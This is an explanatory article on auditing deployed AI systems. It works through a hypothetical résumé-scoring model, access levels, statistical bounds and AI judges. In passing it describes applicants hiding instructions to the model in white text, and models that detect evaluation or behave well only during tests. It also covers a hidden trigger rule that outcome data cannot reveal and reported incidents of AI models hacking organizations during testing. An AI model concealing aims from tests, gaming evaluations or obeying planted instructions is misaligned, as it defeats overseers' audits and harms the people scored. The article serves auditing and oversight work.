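# Auditing AI Systems After Release: What Outcome Data, Internal Inspection and Outside Access Can and Cannot Establish

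## What it means to audit an AI system after release

An audit of an AI system is a structured examination of the system against a stated claim or standard, ending in a reported conclusion. Finance, health care and education have relied on audits for decades, and AI auditing borrows much of its vocabulary from them. But AI auditing is young, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) found no widely adopted norms for conducting it as of January 2024.

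An audit differs from a measurement because it judges a system against a stated standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or characterizes a system and "verification" for confirming whether a specific claim is true. An audit can involve both, and its purpose is to give other people grounds for relying on the result. If the standard isn't settled first, analysts can apply different criteria to the same data and reach opposite conclusions. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) cites the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, as an example. ProPublica, an American news organization, argued that the tool's false alarms disproportionately affected Black defendants. The developer replied that the tool was fair in a different sense,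 because a given score meant the same thing for each group.

Many companies audit their own AI systems. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) point out in *Can AI be Auditable?* that companies rarely share the results of these internal audits and that the public doesn't regard them as independent. In an external audit, the examiner is someone outside the company, who then has to obtain the evidence.

### A model that scores job applications

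In a hypothetical example, a large employer receives 200,000 job applications a year. It uses a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce new text, to score each application from 0 to 100 against the job description. Recruiters read only applications that score 70 or more. The employer says the system is accurate, treats groups alike and ignores sex and race.

The EU's AI Act classes AI hiring systems like this one as high-risk, and New York City requires bias audits of automated tools for employment decisions.

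Five parties have a stake in the case:

- The developer trained the model. It holds the model itself and the training data, but may know little about what its customers do with them.
- The deployer is the employer, which put the model to work. It holds the applications, the scores and the hiring records.
- The auditor examines the employer's claim and reports a conclusion.
- The regulator sets or enforces the rules that the system must meet, and may demand documents or logs.
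- The affected people are the applicants. Each knows their own qualifications and their own result, and almost nothing about anyone else's.

Nobody on this list sees the whole system, which complicates the auditor's job. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company building on someone else's frontier model (one at or near the state of the art) is fully credible only if that model has also been audited. An auditor hired by the employer may therefore need the developer's cooperation as well. Applicants can also supply evidence. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes a mechanism through which people report problems with systems they have encountered, so that an evaluator can look for patterns across the reports. For example, four hundred similar reports from applicants over fifty might point to a fault that one rejected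 applicant's complaint would not reveal.

### Evaluation, monitoring and investigation

Three other activities resemble an audit and often feed into one.

A pre-release evaluation tests a system before the public or a customer uses it. The developer in the hiring case might run the model on 5,000 old applications and compare its scores with the judgments of experienced recruiters. Such tests are useful, but Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) write in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that they mostly take place in controlled environments that cannot reproduce the dynamics of real use. Evaluation before and after release can overlap, since an auditor may well rerun a developer's old tests on the live system. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats the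 two as a continuum of oversight.

Monitoring is repeated measurement of a system in operation, usually by the companies that build or run it. The employer might track the average score each week, the number of failed uploads and the volume of complaints. In health care, *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) describes developers watching for instability and drift (gradual change in how the system behaves), while the organizations that adopt a professional tool check whether it is safe in their clinical work. Rao and colleagues define monitoring more broadly, as any type of measurement after deployment, which makes an audit one kind of monitoring. This section uses the narrower sense because a company's routine monitoring has no set end point and normally produces no conclusion for outsiders. An auditor can still use the monitoring records as evidence after checking how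 the company produced them.

An incident investigation starts from a known harm and works back to its cause. Suppose a well-qualified engineer scores 4 out of 100 because the software lost the second page of her résumé. The investigator tries to find out why the page was lost and who should have noticed. An auditor starts from the employer's claim and checks whether it holds across all the applications, which a single case can't show. But investigations and audits prompt each other, and Brundage and colleagues want serious incidents to trigger a fresh review of the system.

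All this work draws on overlapping evidence. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists three main categories of information from deployed systems: data on how companies integrate and use a model, on the use of particular applications, and on impacts and incidents. Reviewers can use this information to compare what happened with what the earlier risk analysis predicted.

### What release changes

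The most obvious difference is that live applicants adapt, while the old applications in a test set stay the same. Applicants trade tips about which phrases score well, and some may hide instructions to the model in white text. Vadlamani and colleagues note more generally that the mix of inputs shifts over time, people change their behavior in response to a system's outputs, and unintended uses appear, as happened with Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016. Rao and colleagues also note that researchers have found some models detecting that they are being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that these models behave differently in ordinary use.

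Some harms become visible only in large numbers. Suppose 30 percent of men and 28 percent of women reach the employer's cutoff of 70. In a sample of 100 men and 100 women, that is a difference of two people, which chance could easily produce or erase. Across 100,000 men and 100,000 women, it means 2,000 fewer women than men reach a recruiter, even if no single application looks wrong. If other employers buy the same model, the same applicants may lose out at each of them.

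An audit after release can also depend on records kept from the beginning. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that information about failures, operating conditions and exposure (roughly, how much the system was used and by whom) may be impossible to recover later. For example, if an employer deletes every application that scores below 70, an auditor can't compare the applicants who passed with those who didn't.

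### The model and the deployed system

A deployed system is the model together with the prompts, filters, tools and settings through which people use it. In the hiring case, one piece of software extracts text from each uploaded file, and a filter removes names and photographs. A system prompt, which is a set of instructions sent with every request, describes a good candidate. The employer can also raise or lower the cutoff without changing the model. A fault in any of these parts can produce an unfair result even when the model is sound, and a good filter can hide a model's faults.

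The parts of an AI system that surround the model can greatly affect its output. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports repeated tests in which xAI's model Grok 4 scored a piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science. In October 2025, scores from the web version ranged from 10 to 92, with a mean of 33.2. Two weeks later they ranged from 70 to 75, though xAI had documented no change of version. Over the same period, the mean score through the API, the interface that lets other software send requests to the model, stayed at 24.8. An auditor who tested only the API would have seen a stable and fairly skeptical model, and would have missed the rise in scores on the web version that the public used.

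Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, give such changes a name. A silent update is a change to a deployed system that materially affects what users experience, without public disclosure. They sort changes after deployment by layer:

- Model-layer changes alter the model itself, for instance through further training or through compression that makes it cheaper to run.
- System-layer changes alter the prompts, filters, tools or routing around it.
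- Surface-layer changes create differences between the places where people meet the model, such as a chatbot and an API.

A provider can change the model behind an API name without changing the name. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the name "deepseek-chat" in its API while the model behind it went through ten releases in nineteen months. DeepSeek documented those releases, but a customer who never read the notes could not have learned of them from the name. Undocumented changes are harder to count. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints, the individual addresses at which providers serve models, for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes. Their method detects shifts in output but cannot tell whether a new model or new hardware or software underneath it caused them, and the count does not show how many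 were harmful.

### What is inside the model

A language model is a neural network, a very long series of arithmetic operations. Its weights are numbers, set by training, that determine how strongly each part of the network influences the next. They stay the same for every applicant. Activations are the numbers the network computes while it processes a particular input, so each application produces its own set. Fine-tuning is further training that adjusts the weights. A gradient measures how much a result would change if a weight or an input changed slightly, which helps in searching for inputs that cause failures.

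The model writes its output in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token *i* in its vocabulary the network computes a number *z*ᵢ, and software turns these numbers into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

It then draws the next token at random, using those probabilities. T is the "temperature", a setting that the developer or deployer chooses. A low temperature makes the most likely token come up nearly every time, and a high one spreads the chances more evenly. The same application can therefore score 71 in the morning and 68 in the afternoon, which in the hiring case determines whether it is read or rejected. Some variation remains even when the temperature is fixed. Chauvin and colleagues explain that the *z* values themselves vary slightly, because other requests in the same batch affect the computation and providers send successive requests to different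 chips.

Many models also write a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before the answer. Here it might include an applicant's years of experience and a missing qualification, and end with a score. The employer may store this text or delete it, and some developers don't show it to customers.

### Levels of access

An auditor's options depend on what the developer and deployer provide. The table follows Casper and colleagues' scheme and gives one use of each level of access in the hiring case.

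| Access | What the auditor gets | One thing the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Submit applications and record the scores |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as token probabilities | See how close the model came to giving a different score |
| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune | Train a small classifier to see whether the activations reveal an applicant's sex |
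| Outside-the-box | Code, documentation, training data, deployment details and internal test results | Read the system prompt and look for criteria that favor one group |

Outside-the-box access is separate from the other three, so an auditor could have every document the company wrote about the system and still be unable to send it an application. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model through an interface but cannot copy the weights. This arrangement is meant to address developers' fear that the weights will be stolen.

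Brundage and colleagues count a model's chain of thought as grey-box information and include training data in white-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues class training data as outside-the-box access. The phrase "white-box access" alone is therefore ambiguous in an audit report, and readers need a list of what the auditor received. Vadlamani and colleagues write that outside researchers and users typically have black-box access, trusted third-party auditors have grey-box access, regulators have grey- or white-box access, and a company's own teams have white-box access. How much access an outside auditor should have is disputed, and it affects how much confidence the audit's conclusion can carry, which Brundage and colleagues propose to grade on a four-step scale.

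### Two routes to an answer

An auditor can test the employer's claim with an aggregate audit, which measures outcomes over many cases. The auditor collects thousands of scores, compares them with an independent judgment of the applicants, and calculates how often the system errs and whether the errors or pass rates differ between men and women or between racial groups. The auditor can use live records or write test applications.

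The other route is to examine how the model produces the scores. The auditor can read the chain of thought for signs that an applicant's sex or race entered into the reasoning. With deeper access, the auditor can use internal inspection, which means examining activations and weights to learn how the model produces its outputs. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users. An auditor who worries that a model tailors its answers to users' politics could compare its replies to self-described conservatives and liberals, or check whether a classifier can identify a user's politics from the model's internal representations.

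The employer's statement gives both routes an obvious place to start. "Accurate" and "treats groups alike" describe the system's results, while "ignores sex and race" describes what happens inside the system as it produces a score.

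## Turning a claim into something an audit can test

An auditor can't test a claim the employer makes about its screener until someone settles what would make the claim false. "Treats groups alike", for instance, might become "last year, the shares of men and women who scored 70 or more differed by no more than two percentage points". That version specifies the groups, the outcome, the period and the largest difference allowed, so last year's records could show that it is false.

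Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, give such requirements a common form. A system *f* complies if *g*(*f*) ≤ 0, where *g* measures whatever the requirement is about. For a gap between two groups:

g(f) = |men's pass rate − women's pass rate| − η

Here η is the largest gap allowed. If 30 percent of men and 28 percent of women pass, the screener complies when η is three percentage points and fails when it is one. The value of η has to come from a law, a contract or the employer's own promise, because data cannot determine it.

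### Seven kinds of claim

Claims about deployed systems differ in what would support or refute them. The table gives an example of each kind for the screener.

| Kind | Example | Evidence needed | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | "Fewer than 1 in 10,000 scores rest on a misread résumé" | A random sample of scores, checked against the original files | Logs and uploaded files |
| Comparison | "Men and women pass at rates within two points of each other" | Scores and sex for many applicants | Logs that record sex, or black-box access for test applications |
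| Existence | "The screener sometimes loses a page" | One verified case proves it | The file and its score |
| Absence | "The screener never rewards hidden text" | One verified case refutes it; a wide search without a find lends support | Black-box at least; code and white-box for a deeper search |
| Reason | "Sex plays no part in the score" | Scores for applications that differ only in signs of sex; a study of how the model computes the score | Black-box can refute it; white-box gives stronger support |
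| Disposition | "The model has no hidden aim" | Behavior in varied settings, including ones that don't look like tests; internal signs of concealment | White-box, plus training data and records |
| Process | "We monitor every scored application" | Logs checked against an independent count; settings; interviews | Outside-the-box |

Some experimental evidence supports the differences in the last column. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied each network's size, the number of queries it got and how much of the audited model it could see. When the auditing network was reasonably large, more queries cut the average error in estimating the gap between two groups by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible gap. More access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because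 the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain the information needed to estimate it.

Access mattered much more when the task was to catch a developer who answered a query with the model's response to a different input. An auditing network that saw only yes-or-no predictions did no better than guessing, no matter how many queries it had. The audited models in both experiments were small classifiers with five inputs and synthetic data, so the effect sizes may not carry over to a language model.

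Process claims concern what a company does around the model, and an auditor can learn little about that from the model's outputs. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and uses classifiers to block help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors chat with its models to give feedback, which carried about 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the blocking also switched off the logging, so an auditor who sampled only the log of flagged traffic would probably have noticed nothing.

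To catch a gap like this, an auditor needs a count from another source. In the hiring case, the auditor could compare the number of requests on the developer's invoices with the number of entries in the employer's monitoring log. Anthropic later searched the raw transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. It might therefore be true that the gap led to no serious misuse, even though it would be false to claim that the filters covered every exchange.

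### One case can refute, but clean cases cannot prove

Suppose the employer claims that the screener never loses a page. A single two-page résumé that reached the model as one page refutes the claim, once the auditor has checked that the file was intact and that the deployed system processed it. But 50,000 résumés that came through whole don't prove it, because the claim also covers files nobody has uploaded yet. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out this fundamental asymmetry in auditing, where finding a failure mode proves that a system isn't robust but passing a targeted set of tests doesn't certify that it is.

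An auditor can prove a claim of absence if it covers a closed list of cases. For example, an auditor could confirm that "no application lost a page last year" by checking all 200,000 files without error. The list has to be complete, which is harder than it sounds. In July 2026 Anthropic said that it had reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation runs and found three incidents in which its models had hacked into other organizations, according to PBS News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). The office of US Representative Casar wrote to ask whether the company could affirm that there were no others.

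SecurityWeek reported that the review had missed a separate batch of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while gathering material for an outside investigator. A scan of that batch turned up a fourth incident, from January 2026. It could still be accurate to say that the review found three incidents in the runs it covered, but the claim that there were only three was false. Reading the original 141,000 transcripts more carefully would not have exposed the error, because the fourth incident was in a different batch.

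### Two screeners with the same record

Suppose two screeners, A and B, have each scored the same 100,000 logged applications and agree on every score. Screener B has one extra rule, which adds 40 points to any application that mentions the Larkfield Rowing Club, but none of the logged applications mentions it.

A and B have the same outcome data, so every figure an auditor could calculate from it, such as the error rate or the pass rate for women, is the same for both, however sophisticated the analysis.

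Collecting more data helps only if the trigger phrase turns up. Srivastava (2026) calculates in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* that if a fraction ε of applications contain the trigger, the chance that none of *m* randomly drawn applications contains it is (1 − ε)^m. If one applicant in a million uses the phrase, there is about a 90 percent chance that it appears in none of 100,000 applications. For a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, the auditor would need ln(20)/ε applications, or about three million, which this employer would take 15 years to receive.

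The auditor could write test applications instead of waiting for real ones. Srivastava shows that if the trigger is equally likely to be anywhere, the probability that *m* tests will hit it is at most *m*ε, even when the auditor chooses each test in light of the earlier results. For 100,000 tests, that limit is 10 percent. If a former engineer tells the auditor where to look, one test might be enough.

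The hidden rule becomes important when the applicants change. Suppose that word gets around, and next year a tenth of applicants mention the club. If B scores all of them wrongly and everyone else correctly, its error rate will be 10 percent, while A's will be zero. The old logs are identical, so an auditor who relies on them has to make the same forecast for both screeners, and it can't be right for both. Srivastava proves a general version. When the auditor draws cases at random, no method of estimating later risk can guarantee an expected error below

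(δL / 4)(1 − ε)^m

where δ is the trigger's share of later cases and *L* is the difference it makes to the average loss, on a scale from 0 to 1. With δ at 0.1 and *L* at 1, the limit here is about 2.3 percentage points.

Other evidence can separate A from B. If the rule is a line in the employer's scoring software, an auditor with outside-the-box access can read it. If training put the rule into the model's weights, no such line exists, and the auditor has to look for the rule through internal inspection.

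If the employer claims only that men and women passed at similar rates in those 100,000 applications, the rowing-club rule is irrelevant. The claim is true of both screeners or of neither, and an auditor who confirms it for B has made no mistake. Cen and Alur distinguish retrospective audits, which examine past behavior, from prospective ones, which examine a system before release or on cases that have not yet arisen. New York City's hiring law leans toward retrospective audits, since its rules call for historical data and permit test data only when there is too little historical data. An employer could pass such an audit with screener B but would be wrong to present the result as evidence that the screener has no hidden rules.

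### Reasons and dispositions

Outcome data can also mislead about a system's reasons when nothing in the system is rare or hidden. Suppose a screener takes three points off women's scores and adds three points for volunteer work, which women in this pool list more often than men. Men and women may pass at equal rates even though the screener used sex. Another screener might ignore sex but reward unbroken employment, and pass fewer women as a result. So pass rates alone don't show whether a screener uses sex. Casper and colleagues warn that systems can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still be biased in their underlying reasoning. Developers who know the tests can make this worse by adjusting outputs only on the test cases.

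Black-box access lets an auditor refute a claim about a model's reasons, such as the claim that it ignores an applicant's sex. The auditor can submit the same résumé many times, half with "women's chess team" and half with "men's chess team". If the average scores differ by more than the model's random variation explains, sex, or at least this sign of it, affected the scores. If the averages match, that is evidence about this résumé and this phrase, but weaker evidence about other résumés and phrases.

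Cen and Alur point out that a black-box audit can't reveal what developers intended, and that intent affects blame under much of US law. An auditor who wants to know whether someone designed the screener to favor men needs documents and interviews.

Claims about dispositions are even harder to test, because a disposition may not have appeared in the model's behavior yet. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves a one-sided limit on what behavior can establish. A model that treats two inputs differently must be able to tell them apart, but it may also be able to tell apart inputs that it treats alike. Behavioral tests can therefore show that a model can distinguish two inputs, but not that it can't, unless the auditor assumes that the model is cooperating. For example, a screener that gives men and women the same scores might be unable to detect an applicant's sex, or might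 detect it and not use it.

The same reasoning applies to hidden aims. A model that recognizes tests and behaves well only during them leaves the same test record as one that always behaves well. Mahran shows that no behavioral test can detect a perfect imitation. That limit holds in principle, but real models may be unable to imitate perfectly, so behavioral tests can still catch clumsy concealment.

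Internal access improves the evidence but doesn't make it conclusive. Goyal and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to detect lies told by four language models. With the most data and access, the probes averaged 0.99 on the type of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on new types, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Looking for an unknown aim is more like detecting a new type of lie, so a probe that finds nothing is fairly weak evidence that the model has no such aim.

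### Who has to prove what

Most audits end with suggestive but inconclusive evidence, so the auditor needs a rule for deciding. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a default, called the null hypothesis, and abandons it only if the evidence against it is strong enough. The burden of proof falls on the auditor if the default is that the screener complies, and on the employer if the default is that it doesn't.

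When compliance is the default, the auditor can err by flagging a compliant system (a false alarm) or clearing a non-compliant one (a miss). Suppose 30 percent of men pass, and the employer claims that men's pass rate exceeds women's by at most two percentage points. The auditor flags the screener if the gap in a random sample exceeds a cutoff. The table shows how often each error would occur.

| Sample per sex | Cutoff | False alarms if the true gap is 2 points | Misses if the true gap is 6 points |
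|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 points | 16% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 5.3 points | 5% | 36% |
| 10,000 | 4 points | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

For a given sample, raising the cutoff means fewer false alarms but more misses, and only better evidence reduces both. Choosing the cutoff is partly a moral and legal question, because false alarms hurt the employer and misses hurt the applicants.

Reversing the default changes the outcome. Suppose the employer now has to prove that the gap is at most two points, with no more than a 5 percent risk of wrongly clearing a system with a larger gap. With 1,000 applicants of each sex, women in the sample would have to pass *more* often than men, by about 1.3 points. A screener that truly passes both sexes at the same rate would be cleared only about a quarter of the time with that sample, but more than nine times in ten with 10,000 of each. If the smaller sample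 shows a gap of three points, the evidence can't overturn either default, so the screener is treated as compliant under one and non-compliant under the other.

The default also affects how much evidence the auditor receives. Cen and Alur observe that when the law presumes compliance, a company has little reason to hand over data that could only hurt it. They criticize New York City's rules, which call for enough historical data to be "statistically significant" but don't specify a null hypothesis. Statistical significance can count against a null hypothesis but can't confirm one. If the default is compliance, an employer with a fair screener could supply data forever without producing a significant result.

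To counter the incentive to withhold evidence, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company denies access without adequate justification, as financial auditors already do.

Some reviewers of AI companies already put the burden of proof on the company. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the company's claim that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. METR did not have to show that the risk was high to reach this conclusion, and the finding does not prove that it was.

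For claims that a system has no serious failures, Zhou and colleagues test two default assumptions together. In the hiring case, the first might be that the screener judges at least 90 percent of applications correctly in every group that makes up at least 5 percent of applicants. The second is that the auditor's search will settle on a group where the screener falls short of that standard within a set budget of cases. The method limits the rate of false alarms even though the auditor can choose each case based on the last and stop at any time. The auditor can sometimes reach a conclusion after as few as 20 cases.

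Strong evidence against the second default means that the screener has passed this audit. It also supports the broader claim that no such group exists, but only if the auditor's search method would find a failing group whenever there is one. Even then, the result covers only groups above the chosen size. Screener B could pass because applicants who mention the Larkfield Rowing Club make up far less than 5 percent of the pool.

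## Measuring how often something happens

Suppose an auditor wants to know how often the employer's screener scores an applicant based on a misread résumé. The auditor first defines "misread" precisely enough that two people looking at the same file will usually agree. For example, a résumé might count as misread if the text that reached the model lacks a job, degree or qualification that appears in the uploaded file. The auditor also has to decide whether to count applications or applicants. One person may apply for six jobs with the same résumé, so the share of applications misread can differ from the share of applicants affected.

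The auditor then draws a random sample from the complete log, so that every application has a known chance of selection. Suppose a random number generator picks 2,000 of last year's 200,000 applications, and two people compare each uploaded file with the text the model received. They find 12 misread résumés, a rate of 0.6 percent. Another sample of 2,000 would probably give a slightly different rate, so the auditor reports a 95 percent confidence interval, which here runs from 0.3 to 1.0 percent. (Across many audits, about 95 percent of intervals calculated this way contain the true rate.) For the whole year, this interval corresponds to about 600 to 2,100 misread résumés. The auditor can reject a claim that fewer than 1 in 10,000 résumés were misread, but can't determine whether fewer than 1 in 200 were.

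In this case the uploaded file shows whether the label is right, but most audits have no such reference. In their NIST report, Rao and colleagues list the lack of high-quality reference labels as a barrier to monitoring, because labels for live cases are often late, expensive or unavailable. One participant in NIST's workshops complained that people in the field ignore uncertainty when they record results.

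### Samples that give no rate

Suppose 400 applicants complain, and the auditor confirms that the software misread 300 of their résumés. That is 75 percent of complaints, but the share of all applications it misread could be much higher or lower, because most applicants never learn what text the model received. The complaints do establish that the software misread at least 300 résumés, or 0.15 percent of the year's applications. Workshop participants quoted by Rao and colleagues similarly expected pop-up surveys to draw answers mainly from unhappy users, and they noted that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage.

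Flagged cases have a similar problem. If the employer's software sends suspicious files to a review queue, the auditor can measure how many files in the queue are misread, but not how many misread files the software did not flag.

A test set of hard cases doesn't show how often a system fails in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an updated GPT-5 model complied with the company's standards in 92 percent of more than 1,000 difficult mental-health test conversations. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, and it warns that error rates in such tests don't represent average traffic.

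### What a clean sample can show

Sometimes the auditor finds no failures at all. As with the rowing-club phrase, the chance that *n* independent, randomly chosen cases are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is now the true failure rate. To get a 95 percent upper bound, the auditor finds the rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

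p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three.

By this rule, 3,000 conversations without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.1 percent. At that rate, a service that handles a billion conversations could have a million failures. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the auditor needs about 3 million conversations without a failure.

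Supporting the employer's claim of fewer than 1 misread résumé in 10,000 would take a sample of about 30,000 résumés with none misread. A single misread résumé would raise the required sample size to about 47,000. A system that meets the standard can easily fail such a test. If the true rate is 1 in 20,000, half the claimed limit, the chance of finding no misread résumés among 30,000 is only about 22 percent.

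The rule also assumes that reviewers catch every failure. If they notice only half of the misread résumés, the bound doubles to 6/*n*.

Repeated cases from the same person weaken the evidence too. If 3,000 applications came from 1,000 people who each sent the same file three times, the auditor has really checked 1,000 files, and the upper bound is 0.3 percent instead of 0.1. Usually the cases are similar but not identical. A standard approximation for the effective sample size is then

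n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

where *m* is the number of cases per person and *r* is the correlation between them, from 0 for unrelated cases to 1 for identical ones. With 20 messages from each of 500 users and a correlation of 0.3, 10,000 messages carry about as much information as 1,500 independent ones. The auditor would learn more by sampling more users and fewer messages from each.

### Sampling more heavily where failures are likely

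Reviewers checking a simple random sample spend most of their time on files with nothing wrong. In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the cases into groups, samples each group separately and weights each group's results by its size. For example, if the extracted text looks suspiciously short in 4,000 of the employer's 200,000 applications, the auditor can sample those 4,000 separately from the rest.

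| Group | Applications | Sampled | Misread in sample | Estimated misread in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspiciously short text | 4,000 | 1,000 | 250 | 1,000 |
| All others | 196,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 196 |

The estimated total is 1,196 misread résumés, or 0.6 percent. An auditor who forgot the weights would divide 251 by 2,000 and report 12.6 percent. With the weights, the margin of error is about 40 percent smaller than for a simple random sample of 2,000. Most of the uncertainty comes from the single misread résumé in the larger group, which counts as 196 in the estimated total. The reviewers could easily have found none or three by chance.

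Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, use a similar correction for data collected for another purpose. They weight each case by how common its type is in the population, divided by how likely the collector was to select it. The correction requires every type of case to have some chance of selection, so it can't correct a sample that contains only flagged files.

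### Correcting for an imperfect judge

People can't read 3 million conversations, so auditors often use an AI judge, a model that labels each case. A judge's sensitivity is the share of real cases it flags. Its specificity is the share of all other cases it correctly leaves unflagged, and the rest are false alarms. The share of cases it flags is therefore

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

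Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose 0.07 percent of users show signs of a mental-health emergency, and the judge has 90 percent sensitivity and a 0.1 percent false-alarm rate. Among a million users, the judge correctly flags 630 of the 700 real cases and wrongly flags about 999 of the other 999,300 users. About 61 percent of its flags are therefore false, despite the low false-alarm rate.

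The flagged rate in this example is 0.163 percent, and the formula correctly converts it back to 0.07 percent. But this works only if the auditor knows the false-alarm rate very accurately. If that rate were 0.15 percent instead of 0.1, the same flagged rate would imply a true rate of only 0.014 percent. If the auditor estimates the false-alarm rate by running the judge on 10,000 users whom experts have confirmed as ordinary, and the judge wrongly flags 10, the 95 percent interval for that rate is about 0.05 to 0.18 percent. The corrected estimate could then be anywhere from zero to 0.13 percent.

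A better plan is to have experts check separate samples of flagged and unflagged users. Suppose they check 1,000 flagged users and find that about 39 percent are real cases, then check 10,000 unflagged users and find no real cases. By the rule of three, up to 0.03 percent of unflagged users could still be missed cases. The true rate across both groups is then between roughly 0.06 and 0.10 percent.

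### OpenAI's estimate of mental-health emergencies

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users and 0.01 percent of messages showed possible signs of emergencies related to psychosis or mania. City AM's *ChatGPT* converts the first figure to roughly 560,000 people a week, which implies about 800 million weekly users.

OpenAI calls the figures initial estimates that may change materially. It explains in a footnote that catching a useful share of rare cases means accepting some false alarms, and that even a very accurate test for a rare disease may flag more healthy people than sick ones. But in the post, OpenAI doesn't give a sensitivity, false-alarm rate, sample size or interval for the estimate, or specify whether the 0.07 percent is a raw flagged rate or a corrected one.

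The difference could be large. If 0.07 percent is the raw rate, the number of people affected depends on the judge's errors as follows.

| Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | True share of users | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01% | 0.067% | 530,000 |
| 90% | 0.05% | 0.022% | 180,000 |
| 50% | 0.01% | 0.12% | 960,000 |
| 50% | 0.05% | 0.04% | 320,000 |

These error rates are hypothetical, but nothing in the post rules them out.

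Whether an audit counts users or messages also matters. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 ordinary messages, and its errors are independent. A user who sends 50 messages in a week then has about a 0.5 percent chance of at least one false flag, seven times OpenAI's estimate for users. Judging messages one at a time can also miss cases, because signs of risk can be subtle and spread across messages, as OpenAI notes in a post about recognizing context in sensitive conversations.

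Expert labels would help, but experts disagree too. When clinicians rated whether ChatGPT's responses were desirable, they agreed 71 to 77 percent of the time. If two raters make independent errors at the same rate, 75 percent agreement means each is right about 85 percent of the time. An auditor can't confirm a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent with labels that are wrong 15 percent of the time. The clinicians were rating responses to serious situations, though, and they might agree more often about whether an ordinary user shows signs of psychosis.

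An outsider who has only the post can check little beyond the arithmetic. OpenAI could make the estimate much easier to assess by publishing the definition it used, the number of users sampled and flagged, and the results of expert checks on both flagged and unflagged users. Outside clinicians with access to the judge could test it on conversations they had labeled themselves. That would give some idea of its sensitivity, but measuring its false-alarm rate requires ordinary conversations. An auditor with access to the logs could draw users at random and have clinicians label their conversations without knowing which ones the judge had flagged.

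Comparing figures from different years would also require a fixed definition. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable because its tools change, so a fall from 0.07 to 0.05 percent could reflect a new definition.

### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures that haven't yet appeared in testing. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt that looks harmless after one try might still produce a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. The researchers estimate each test prompt's chance of producing such an answer, which they call its elicitation probability. They then use the highest of these probabilities to predict the highest in a much larger set of prompts.

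The forecast relies on a pattern among the prompts most likely to produce the bad output. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* reaches or exceeds. For large *n*, −ln *Q*(*n*) tends to shrink by a constant factor each time *n* grows tenfold. Suppose one prompt in 100 has at least a 0.01 percent chance of producing the bad output, and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.1 percent chance. Then −ln *Q* falls from 9.2 to 6.9, which is 0.75 times its earlier value. Multiplying by 0.75 twice more gives about 3.9, so one prompt in 100,000 should have at least a 2 percent chance. The researchers fit this pattern to the ten highest probabilities in the test set.

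The method was tested on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When 900 prompts were used to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to warn a developer of a serious problem but too rough to verify a claim such as "fewer than one in a million". Across all the sample sizes tested, the forecasts were too low about a third of the time.

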